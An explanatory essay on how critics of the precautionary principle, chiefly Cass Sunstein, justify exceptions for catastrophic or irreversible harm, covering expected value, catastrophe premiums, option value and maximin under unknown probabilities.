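# How critics of the precautionary principle define their exception for catastrophic harm

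## The precautionary principle, the case against it, and the need for an exception

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with scientifically uncertain hazards. The rules share the idea that a lack of proof of harm is not a sufficient reason to withhold protective measures. German environmental policy adopted a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the 1970s, and the idea has since spread to treaties, European Union law and national regulation. Much of its appeal comes from cases like asbestos, where governments waited for proof of a link to lung disease and got it too late to prevent a great deal of harm.

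The principle also has well-known critics, most of them American lawyers and policy analysts, who think it is a bad guide to decisions or no guide at all. Several of them still make an exception for catastrophes, accepting more precaution than they otherwise would if the possible harm is bad enough. They disagree about how bad, how likely and how well understood the harm must be, and about how much society should give up to avoid it. Their reasons for needing an exception depend on their objections to the principle.

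### Weak and strong versions

In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counted at least twenty definitions of the principle and placed them on a continuum from weak to strong. The standard example of a weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

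The weak version of the principle demands little. Turner and Hartzell (2004) pointed out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that a government can comply with it while doing nothing, as long as it gives a reason other than scientific uncertainty. In *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, Stone (2001) complained that hardly anyone in the real disputes insists on full certainty; people argue over how much to do, given what they know and what it would cost. Sunstein accepts the weak version. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he called it a truism, but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans had agreed in a poll that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

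Strong versions of the principle require much more. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed on a statement calling for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm no longer has to be serious or irreversible. The statement also shifts the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity, but does not specify what the proposer has to prove. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, set a standard that few activities could meet when he told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that where there is a risk of significant damage, an activity should wait until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

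Sunstein criticizes a version of this kind. As he defines it, the strong principle requires governments to regulate anything that might endanger health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. A danger must have some minimum scientific credibility before the principle applies, but he sets that threshold very low.

### The paralysis argument

Critics usually object that a rule like this would bankrupt anyone who followed it. Sunstein (2002) argued instead, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, that the strong version gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. One of his examples was arsenic in American drinking water.

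The legal limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration had sought to cut it to 10. Scientists disagreed about the danger of low doses, but in the worst case the old limit was causing more than 100 deaths a year. The strong principle applies whenever a risk is possible, so it rules out leaving the limit at 50.

The new limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year. The Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would drive people off local water systems and onto private wells, where the water is often worse. Its administrator said this had already happened in places where natural arsenic reached 700 parts per billion or more. The spending might also cause deaths more directly by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one additional death ran from $7 million to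 $50 million, so $200 million could cause between four and nearly 30 deaths a year. The new limit, meanwhile, might save as few as five or six people. It could therefore kill more people than it saved, and that possibility is enough for the strong principle to rule it out too. The principle would also rule out a compromise at 20 parts per billion, which would carry some of both dangers.

Sunstein did not vouch for the mortality estimates, and his argument does not depend on their accuracy. The strong principle allows speculative evidence to count against any activity, including regulation. A defender could raise the standard of evidence enough to exclude the link between spending and deaths, but that would also exclude many of the hazards the principle was meant to catch.

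Drugs and nuclear power raise the same problem as arsenic. Long trials keep dangerous drugs off the market but also delay useful ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Risk analysts use the term "countervailing risk" for a danger that a protective measure creates or increases, and Sunstein thinks protective measures normally carry such risks. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on one hazard and overlook the rest. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

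Defenders answer that Sunstein has refuted a rule few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equally large. This reply is a fair defence of the Rio text but a weaker one of Wingspread, which has no test of severity. It also concedes something to Sunstein, because anyone who compares the harms on the two sides has started to weigh them, as he recommends. But a precautionary rule might still give direction if the harm on one side is far greater than everything on the other.

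### Why catastrophes are a hard case

The critics would mostly replace the principle with ordinary balancing, which means estimating the costs and benefits, acting, watching what happens and correcting. This works well for familiar hazards. Stone imagines someone building a $200,000 house on a hillside that sometimes burns. If records of past fires show an average loss of, say, $200 a year, the owner might reasonably pay $250 a year to be rid of the risk. That calculation depends on there having been many earlier fires, and people were able to go on building houses after each of them.

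A new technology has no such record, and some errors leave no chance to use one. Stone notes that if a car's accelerator sticks, the manufacturer can recall the model and limit the damage, but nobody can recall a genetically modified organism that has spread in the wild. Trial and error works only if people survive the error well enough to do better next time, and in the worst catastrophes they would not. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, bases his case for precaution on this inability to learn from experience.

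People's handling of small probabilities makes matters worse. Sunstein observes that many low-level risks do not register with people at all, and that some people treat a small danger as no danger to avoid living with anxiety. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, adds that politicians have a motive to delay when the costs of precaution come now and the benefits come in the distant future. But during the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took far more precautions than the odds warranted, and some of those precautions, such as extra driving, probably put them in greater danger. People seem to pay too much attention to a small probability when they can picture the harm vividly, and to treat it as zero when they cannot. They may well ignore a catastrophe that has never happened.

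Sunstein already stated the exception briefly in his 2003 article, where he wrote that a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion chance of harm makes no sense "unless the harm would be truly catastrophic".

### States of knowledge and rules of choice

How to act on that "unless" depends on what the decision maker knows. The critics use distinctions from decision theory, without which their exceptions are hard to tell apart.

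A person faces *risk*, in the technical sense, when she can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, as the owner of the house on the hillside can. She faces *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, when she can list the outcomes but has no basis for assigning them probabilities. *Bounded uncertainty* lies between the two, when she knows only that a probability falls within a range, such as 1% to 10%. In *ignorance*, she cannot even list the outcomes. Usage varies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, counts imprecise probabilities as a form of uncertainty and has no separate name for them.

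Under risk, the standard tool is *expected value*: the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between losing $20 for certain and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble's expected loss is $19.80, slightly less than $20, yet most people would rather lose the $20. They pay a little extra to avoid the chance of a large loss, as they do when they buy insurance. If the probability were somewhere between 1% and 10%, the expected loss would be between $19.80 and $198, and the calculation alone could no longer show which option is better.

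*Maximin* does without probabilities. It tells the chooser to look at the worst outcome of each option and take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The encyclopedia has a small example in which higher numbers are better:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Worst outcome | Expected value if A is 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.99 |
| Option 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 14.90 |

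Under maximin, option 1 is better because its worst outcome is 6, compared with 5 for option 2. Option 2 has a much higher expected value, which would remain higher as long as the probability of scenario A was above one in nine. Maximin seems absurdly cautious here because following it means giving up a very likely gain of 8 to avoid an unlikely loss of 1.

If a disaster worth −1,000 replaces the 5, however, the expected value of option 2 falls to 4.85, even though the disaster has only a 1% chance. Both rules now recommend option 1. A large enough catastrophe can therefore justify caution on expected value alone, if someone can estimate its probability. If nobody can, maximin still gives an answer because it needs only a ranking of the outcomes, but neither rule can be applied in complete ignorance.

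### Three parts of a precautionary rule

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson proposed comparing versions of the precautionary principle by three parts that he said they all share. The *damage condition* states what sort of harm is at issue, the *knowledge condition* states how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and the *remedy* is what the rule prescribes when both conditions are met. In the Rio text, the damage must be serious or irreversible, the knowledge may fall short of full certainty, and the remedy is not to use that uncertainty as an excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement covered any harm to health or the environment, and its remedy was "precautionary measures", which it did not specify.

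Manson used the scheme to show how a rule about catastrophes can go wrong. If the damage condition is catastrophe and the knowledge condition is bare possibility, the rule resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The old answer to Pascal is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of prudence. Likewise, any precaution could itself lead to catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell describe the opposite failure, in which the knowledge condition is so strict that the rule no longer applies to the uncertain cases for which people wanted it. A workable exception therefore needs a knowledge condition that is stricter than bare possibility but still covers those cases.

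They also show that "precaution" can mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, or arranging in advance to repair it. Arranging for repair is of little use if a catastrophe leaves nobody to carry it out.

The critics' exceptions have the same three parts as the rules they criticise, so Manson's questions also apply to the exceptions: what damage do they cover, how much knowledge do they require, and which remedy do they prescribe?

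### The critics

Sunstein was a law professor at the University of Chicago when he made the paralysis argument, and he has written more on the exception than anyone else here. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, wrote a book on the subject, *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Jonathan Wiener, a professor at Duke Law who reviewed Posner's book, was president of the Society for Risk Analysis in 2008. Under George W. Bush, John Graham ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He and Wiener edited the book *Risk versus Risk* (1995). Indur Goklany, a policy analyst at the US Department of the Interior, wrote a book criticizing how people apply the principle to environmental questions. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should by default be free to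 try new technologies without prior approval.

The word "critic" fits some of these writers better than others. Thierer rejects precaution as a starting point for policy, and Sunstein rejects the strong version while accepting the weak one. Graham told a conference in 2002 that the American government supported precautionary approaches but considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn". Posner mainly wants to extend cost-benefit analysis to disasters that others leave out of it. Goklany and Wiener are closer to reformers, and Sunstein cites both for their efforts to amend the principle. Wiener wants precaution against rare catastrophes, but only after analyzing what the precaution itself might cause.

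## Sunstein on catastrophes whose odds can be estimated, and on irreversible harm

Three years after his brief remark about one-in-a-billion chances, Sunstein developed the exception into several principles of increasing strength in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He treats catastrophic harm and irreversible harm separately because a harm can be one without being the other. For example, an influenza pandemic may kill millions of people and then end, while the extinction of a beetle species is permanent but may cause no human deaths.

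For Sunstein, a harm is catastrophic only if it would kill at least hundreds of thousands of people, and perhaps millions. This threshold is much stricter than the Rio text's "serious or irreversible damage." Arsenic in drinking water, at 100 deaths a year, would take a thousand years to kill 100,000 people. Most hazards debated under the precautionary principle therefore fall outside his exception. His definition is still broader than Posner's, which requires a threat to humanity's survival. Because Sunstein states the threshold in lives, it doesn't directly apply to a disaster that mainly destroys something else, such as an ecosystem or a system of government.

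### Respecting expected value

The modest version of Sunstein's catastrophe principle requires only that governments count a catastrophe at its full expected value. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die, the expected number of deaths is 200. At $6 million a life, eliminating that risk is worth $1.2 billion, the same as preventing 200 certain deaths.

The $6 million is a "value of a statistical life", the kind of figure American agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will give up for a little more safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $600 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $6 million to prevent one expected death. The official figures have risen since Sunstein wrote, and the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*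 (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, the same precaution would be worth about $2.8 billion.

This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) explain in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that the standard method multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, so it makes no difference whether the deaths come all at once or a few at a time. Sunstein thinks the method needs restating for catastrophes because people fail to apply it there. In a 2007 version of his example, which Rheinberger and Treich quote, he compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with an even chance of 400 deaths and the certainty of 200. The expected toll is the same in all three cases, but he worries that governments would often address the risk of 200 million deaths last.

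The modest version justifies less spending than Sunstein suggested in 2003, when he said that a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion chance could make sense if the harm were truly catastrophic. At those odds, 200 million deaths come to 0.2 expected deaths, worth $1.2 million. Even the deaths of eight billion people come to eight expected deaths, or $48 million, if the calculation leaves out future generations. Neither sum is a huge investment for a national government, so expected value alone does not support his earlier suggestion. The severity threshold also doesn't affect the arithmetic, which works the same way for 20 deaths as for 20 million. The threshold only marks the kind of case in which Sunstein expects people to get the arithmetic wrong.

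### Sunstein's survey

Sunstein also surveyed people on how they weigh such cases. According to Rheinberger and Treich, respondents had to set priorities among disasters with death tolls from 2,000 to 200 million, and they tended to favour preventing the likelier, smaller ones.

That result doesn't show what people's reasons were. Some may have treated the tiny probability as zero, as Sunstein suspects. Others may have doubted the stated odds, or wanted to be reasonably sure that the government's effort would save somebody.

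Those who chose the smaller disaster did not necessarily get the expected values wrong, either. Rheinberger and Treich list the survey as evidence of "catastrophe acceptance", which they define as preferring the risk with the wider spread of outcomes when the expected toll is the same. If the expected tolls are equal, a respondent can choose either disaster without getting the expected values wrong. It would be much better evidence of neglect if respondents preferred to tackle the smaller disaster even when the larger one had the higher expected toll.

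Other surveys have produced similar results to Sunstein's. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show the opposite and three are mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, for example, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and only 20% thought the single accident was worse. Participants in a study of road safety said they would hold the authorities accountable for many small accidents but saw a rare large one as a random event.

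These surveys are weak evidence about catastrophes in Sunstein's sense. Most involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and only his own involves more than 100,000. The choices are hypothetical, and few people are used to deciding for a whole society. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 78% of subjects preferred to gamble with 600 lives when the question described the outcomes as deaths, but 72% preferred the certain outcome when it described the same outcomes as lives saved.

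### A premium for catastrophe

Sunstein's stronger version adds a catastrophe premium, an amount above the expected value of the loss that society pays to avoid a catastrophe. Eliminating the one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths would then be worth more than $1.2 billion. He argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population at the time, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. A country that lost two-thirds of its people might also lose its hospitals, courts and food supply, and many of the survivors might die or live much worse as a result.

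This argument is persuasive, but it is partly about which losses to count. An analyst who could estimate the deaths and misery that follow a social breakdown would include them in the expected value, like any other losses. The premium stands in for these losses when an analyst counts only the immediate deaths.

Risk aversion supports a premium in the stricter sense. People who buy insurance pay more than their expected loss, and Sunstein thinks a society may reasonably do the same to avoid mass death. But if most people would rather prevent the smaller, likelier disaster, as the surveys suggest, a government that pays a premium on their behalf overrides their stated preferences, even though the value of a statistical life rests on what people are willing to pay. Sunstein can reply that respondents fail to grasp large numbers. That is plausible for 200 million deaths, but less so for 30 deaths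 on the Underground.

Sunstein's remaining reason for a premium is that politicians have an incentive to delay, and a premium would work against it. This reason implies only that governments tend to do too little about the catastrophe, not that it is any worse than its expected value suggests. The same politicians would also have to agree to the premium.

A disagreement about how averse society should be to catastrophe can make an enormous difference to the size of the premium. One formula that Rheinberger and Treich discuss counts an event with *d* deaths as *d*^γ, where the exponent γ measures the attitude to catastrophe. If γ is 1, only expected deaths matter, and if it is above 1, large disasters get extra weight. Applied to Sunstein's example, the formula makes the one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths 1,000,000^(γ−1) times as important as 200 certain deaths:

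| γ | Weight relative to 200 certain deaths | Value of eliminating the risk, if 200 certain deaths count as $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1.2 billion |
| 1.1 | about 4 | about $4.8 billion |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | $1.2 trillion |

Rheinberger's own study of choices about road accidents produced an estimate of 0.84, which would turn the premium into a discount of almost 90%. Applying an estimate from accidents that kill a handful of people to a disaster that kills 200 million would be unwise, but there is no obviously better source.

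A premium can also conflict with other things people value. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same whether they fly together or split up, but if they fly together, none of them will be left to grieve for the others. The family therefore has good reason to take the same plane, even though they could all die at once. This reasoning hardly applies to a whole country, because its survivors would lose much of what they depend on as well as people they love. Social breakdown therefore seems a better basis for the premium than a general dislike of many people dying at once.

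### Irreversible harm and option value

Under Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm and lack information about how large or likely it is should pay something to keep open the possibility of preventing it later. He compares this to buying a financial option, such as the right to buy a share at $50 six months from now. The buyer doesn't have to use the right, but has it if the share price goes up.

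The principle on irreversible harm depends on what "irreversible" means. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, pointed out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time can't be recovered. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't justify special precautions, so the change must also be for the worse and reasonably large. But if permanence matters only because it makes a harm more serious, the principle becomes part of the one on catastrophes, or of a similar principle for significant harms.

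Irreversibility also matters for a separate reason, which is option value. Sunstein takes this idea from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. To use invented figures, suppose that logging the forest now would bring in $10 million, while the standing forest is equally likely to turn out to be worth $18 million or nothing, an expected value of $9 million. Anyone who must decide today should choose logging.

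But suppose that a year of research would reveal what the forest is worth, and that logging it a year later would still bring in $9 million. If the forest proves valuable, the authorities keep it, and it is worth $18 million. If it proves worthless, they log it for $9 million. The expected value of waiting is the average of the two, $13.5 million, which is $3.5 million more than logging now. Waiting is worth more because the authorities can still log the forest later, but could not restore it once it was logged. It is therefore worth paying up to $3.5 million to keep the forest standing for the year.

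Fisher later set out three conditions for this extra value. The future costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. The second condition limits what the principle can do about sudden disasters. If research will reveal nothing before the harm arrives, waiting a year provides no new information, and precaution needs a different justification.

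Sunstein also finds a different idea of irreversibility in environmental ethics. People who mourn an extinct species often think that it was unique and that no amount of money could replace it. He agrees that such losses differ in kind from a loss of money, but denies that this makes them infinitely bad, since people routinely trade things they consider irreplaceable against other goods. Parents, for example, take some precautions to protect their children but not every possible one. The idea may help officials understand what is at stake, but they cannot work out from it how much to spend.

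### Why irreversibility can favour waiting

Environmentalists tend to assume that option value supports early action, an approach Sunstein calls "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". Posner used the same reasoning about climate change, arguing that modest cuts in emissions now would give us the option of slowing warming more cheaply later. Sunstein accepts this reasoning but objects that it leaves out the irreversible costs of the cuts themselves. A company that builds a cleaner power plant cannot get its money back if the danger turns out to be small, so this spending, which economists call a sunk cost, also closes off a choice.

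Suppose that equipment costing $10 million would prevent pollution damage that is equally likely to be $22 million or zero. Buying it now would prevent $11 million of damage on average, for a net gain of $1 million. If the authorities wait a year to learn whether the damage is real, and can still prevent $20 million of it by then, they have an even chance of gaining $10 million and otherwise spend nothing. Waiting therefore gains $5 million on average, which is better than buying now. But if most of the damage becomes permanent during that year and only $2 million can still be prevented, the equipment is no longer worth buying, and acting at once would have been better. With these figures, waiting is better as long as more than $12 million of the damage remains preventable.

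Whether irreversibility favours action or delay therefore depends on how much of the harm becomes permanent during the wait and how much money the precaution ties up. Some economists have concluded that uncertainty and irreversibility together justify spending less on climate change. Sunstein disagrees because he thinks the permanent losses from warming justify the permanent costs of larger emissions cuts. His principle alone does not establish this, and he says that everything depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side.

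Precautions can cause permanent physical harm as well as sunk costs. A country that burns less coal may rely more on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible dangers. American courts have faced the same problem. For years some federal appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable, and they usually halted a project if officials had not properly assessed its effects. They made an exception when halting the project would itself do irreparable damage, such as when closing a logging road would leave diseased trees in place and let the infection spread through national forests. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987 and required judges to weigh the harms case by case.

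A government may also lose the option in practice while formally keeping it. In a 1989 case about a development in an unspoiled area, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, observed that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one that has barely begun. Studying the environmental effects after construction has started may therefore be of little use. This supports pausing early, while new information can still change the decision. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) similarly described the principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while people learn more.

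Sunstein adds several reasons why society may not want to pay that premium. Future generations will probably be richer and know more, so they may be better able to deal with some problems than we are, and expensive precautions now could leave them less money to do it. The burden of keeping an option open may fall on the people least able to bear it. Genetic engineering, for instance, may carry irreversible risks, but its benefits are likely to be greatest in poor countries. Flexibility can also be a disadvantage if governments will use it to give in to interest groups or short-term pressures. A binding commitment may then protect the environment better.

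### Harms that are both irreversible and catastrophic

Sunstein combines the two principles for harms that are both irreversible and catastrophic. The scale of the harm justifies a catastrophe premium, and its permanence justifies paying to keep the ability to prevent it, so society should take more precaution than either would justify alone. Global warming, his example throughout, may be both irreversible and catastrophic, because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries and the damage could be extreme.

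The limits on each principle still apply to the combined principle, so it does not justify every measure that would make the catastrophe less likely. Sunstein warns that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm, and that eliminating a worst case sometimes creates far more serious problems than it solves.

The argument for a premium also depends on partial knowledge. Somebody must be able to estimate the odds, because the premium is added to an expected value. The option is worth buying only if important facts are still missing and people expect to learn them. Both conditions can hold when regulators have a rough estimate that research is likely to improve. If they cannot assign any odds, there is no expected value to add a premium to, and Sunstein has a separate version of the principle for that situation.

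## Sunstein on catastrophes whose odds are unknown

A catastrophe premium is added to an expected value, so regulators cannot calculate the premium without probabilities. Sunstein turns to maximin when probabilities are unknown. This is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He proposed this approach in a 2005 book and has restated it several times since, usually with more conditions.

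### The Anti-Catastrophe Principle

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein recommended replacing the precautionary principle with close attention to costs and benefits, policies that steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose, and a "narrow" Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks. He set out the Anti-Catastrophe Principle in the chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), applying it to catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. He wrote that regulators facing such risks "might well do best to follow maximin", which he described as identifying the worst-case scenarios and choosing the approach that eliminates the worst of them. His example was global warming, because scientists at the time could not assign probabilities to the most extreme outcomes.

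Maximin compares the worst outcomes of all the options, including precautions, so describing it as eliminating the worst case is slightly misleading. Suppose a new vaccine might stop an epidemic but might also kill as many people as the epidemic would. Banning the vaccine prevents any deaths from the vaccine but leaves the epidemic unchecked, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the ban.

The 2005 statement of the principle also puts no limit on cost. Sunstein added one the next year in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, where he confined maximin to cases in which the cost is "not huge" and the spending does not divert resources from more pressing problems. A government could therefore be right not to act against a possible catastrophe of unknown likelihood if the precaution was too expensive or the money would do more good elsewhere.

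Sunstein (2024) explains in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* why he finds the alternatives to maximin inadequate for regulators who lack probabilities. One alternative is to wait for better data, as the American government's guidance on regulatory analysis suggested until 2023. But many people can die during the wait, for example early in a pandemic, and officials who lack the information to act usually also lack the information to estimate the harm from delay.

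Regulators sometimes don't need to know the probabilities. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having even at the low end of that range. But regulators can't decide this way if a technology might do anywhere from nothing to $900 billion of damage and might bring benefits in the same range.

Another possibility is the "principle of insufficient reason", under which people who know nothing about the probabilities treat every outcome as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, since they have no reason to think the outcomes equally likely either. The result also depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. The chance of catastrophe is 50% if the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 33% if they are "catastrophe", "moderate harm" and "no harm", even though the evidence is the same.

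### Rawls and Gardiner

Sunstein takes his argument for maximin from the philosopher John Rawls, who was writing about justice and not about regulation. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would hold in it. He argued that they would follow maximin and choose the principles under which the worst position is least bad. He did not recommend the rule for everyday decisions, however. He thought it suited situations with three features:

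- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- She cares very little about what she might gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
- The options she would be turning down have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin is clearest when all three of these features hold to the highest degree. Sunstein compares such a case to a gamble in which a person can lose but cannot really win.

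In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to rebuild the precautionary principle. He imagined a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B, and most people would surely agree, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot. Sunstein points out that this judgement depends on not knowing the odds. If A carried only a one-in-ten-million chance of the bullet, and B would almost certainly bring the slap, A might be the better choice.

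Gardiner concluded that when all three of Rawls's conditions hold, people should take precautions to avoid the worst case. He called this the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle and added that the threat must be "realistic", so that only credible dangers count. Without this threshold, people could invent a catastrophe to set against any option, which is the problem Manson raised with Pascal's wager.

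Sunstein mentions in a footnote that the threshold creates a puzzle, because someone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already assigned it a very low probability. He takes Gardiner to mean that people can sometimes tell that a probability is trivial without being able to say anything more precise. That seems right, but it changes the kind of case the principle covers. If a threat passes the test, the decision maker knows at least that its probability is above some minimum, so she faces uncertainty within very wide bounds rather than a complete absence of probabilities.

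Gardiner requires outcomes to be realistic "in some appropriate sense", which leaves the threshold open. A fixed probability would be an awkward threshold, because it could exclude threats that may sound unrealistic but are still worth eliminating. Sunstein thought it worth $1.2 billion to eliminate a one-in-a-million threat to 200 million lives.

Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops were both reasonable cases for applying his principle. He argued that the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities and that the damage might be catastrophic. He thought climate change also met Rawls's condition that people care little about what they give up, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. But people can care a great deal about a cost they can manage, so Gardiner had already loosened the condition to apply it. Sunstein's first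 objection concerns the same condition.

### Four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are missing, from what he regards as the weakest to the strongest. The first is that the argument is trivial. If people can remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for a dollar, they may as well pay it, and they hardly need a principle to decide that. The philosopher Jon Elster, who applied maximin to nuclear power in 1983, likewise reserved it for choices in which the alternatives have equally good best outcomes.

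Real disputes seldom look like this. Sunstein finds it implausible that governments could care very little about what they would lose by following maximin on climate change. It would require immediate, drastic emissions cuts, which would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty. Eliminating the worst case for every pandemic might mean keeping people at home indefinitely. He therefore largely accepts the objection as it applies to Rawls's conditions. To be useful in hard cases, maximin has to apply even when people care about what they give up, and someone has to show that it still makes sense in those cases.

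A regulator who can't assign probabilities to a catastrophe may also be unable to assign them to the cost of preventing it. In 1983 Elster dismissed solar, wind and water power as "interesting side options", which made it look as if giving up nuclear power would leave only a few unattractive alternatives. Sunstein thinks that Elster's reasoning has held up much better than his remarks about energy, and asks what unstated judgment of probability lay behind those remarks.

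The second objection comes from economists who criticized Rawls, among them Kenneth Arrow, John Harsanyi and Richard Musgrave. They argued that only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose maximin. Sunstein illustrates the objection with two options. The first has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which is absurd.

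Sunstein answers that the example works only because it contains probabilities. If nobody can assign any, choosing the safer option does not show that the chooser would refuse a one-in-a-million risk. He admits that the objection has some force under bounded uncertainty. If regulators know that the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, for example, maximin could still require them to eliminate the risk, whatever the cost.

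Sunstein's answer deals with only part of the problem, because maximin also ignores how much the outcomes differ. It gives up any gain, however large, for the slightest improvement in the worst case, which would be a strange way to choose even when probabilities are unknown. Sunstein addresses this separately by limiting when regulators should use maximin.

A more radical objection is that Knightian uncertainty does not exist. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Someone who drives because she is afraid of flying, or who takes a dangerous job for a certain wage, reveals roughly what she thinks the odds of harm are. Regulators do the same whenever they make a decision.

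Sunstein agrees that choices reveal such estimates but denies that the estimates need to have any basis. An observer could work out probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He also cites Elster's observation that a political scientist could be made to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would think of acting on the number. In another of Sunstein's examples, an urn holds 250 balls, blue and green in unknown proportions, and a player wins $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and loses $1,000 for drawing a green one. An observer could learn something about the player from her willingness to play, but nothing about what is in the urn.

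These examples show that a stated probability can be worthless as a description of the world, but they don't establish as well that a regulator should refuse to use one. Savage's followers can reply that she has to decide somehow, and that a best guess, revised as evidence comes in, will at least keep her decisions consistent. Sunstein considers the formal work on this question inconclusive. He thinks it hasn't ruled out maximin as a rational choice, but he doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

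Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators have records for many repeated hazards, such as workplace accidents and air pollution, and can often estimate a range of probabilities even for unusual ones. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he suggested that they might put the chance of a catastrophic terrorist attack above zero but below 5%, and the chance that climate change would prove catastrophic at no more than 20%. In such cases he thought it sensible to draw up a wide range of scenarios and choose a policy that does well in most or all of them, which need not be the policy with the least bad worst case.

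Sunstein concedes most of this objection, replying only that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some now. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the exception pointless, but it is awkward for his own examples. In 2005 he relied on the lack of probabilities for the worst effects of global warming. By 2024 he was using climate change as an example of a case where regulators might be able to give a range, between 2% and 30%, though he still listed it among the problems that might justify strong precautions when the odds are unknown.

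### What maximin gains and what it gives up

Sunstein himself thinks regulators can do a rough cost-benefit analysis of maximin itself. They should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. He thinks they can often answer both questions even when they cannot assign any probabilities.

He explains this with two options, one with a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, and another with a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6. Maximin favours the first, because −5 is better than −6. But whether that is a good choice depends on what the numbers stand for. If 15 is much better than 10, and hardly anyone would notice the difference between −5 and −6, the second option looks better. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin is much more attractive.

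Sunstein gives a similar example from regulation. Compared with a ban, allowing a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin requires the ban, but Sunstein would allow the technology if the country could easily bear a $10 million loss. He adds that regulators should sometimes follow the opposite rule, *maximax*, and choose the option with the best possible outcome. This makes sense when the options have similar worst cases but one has a far better best case.

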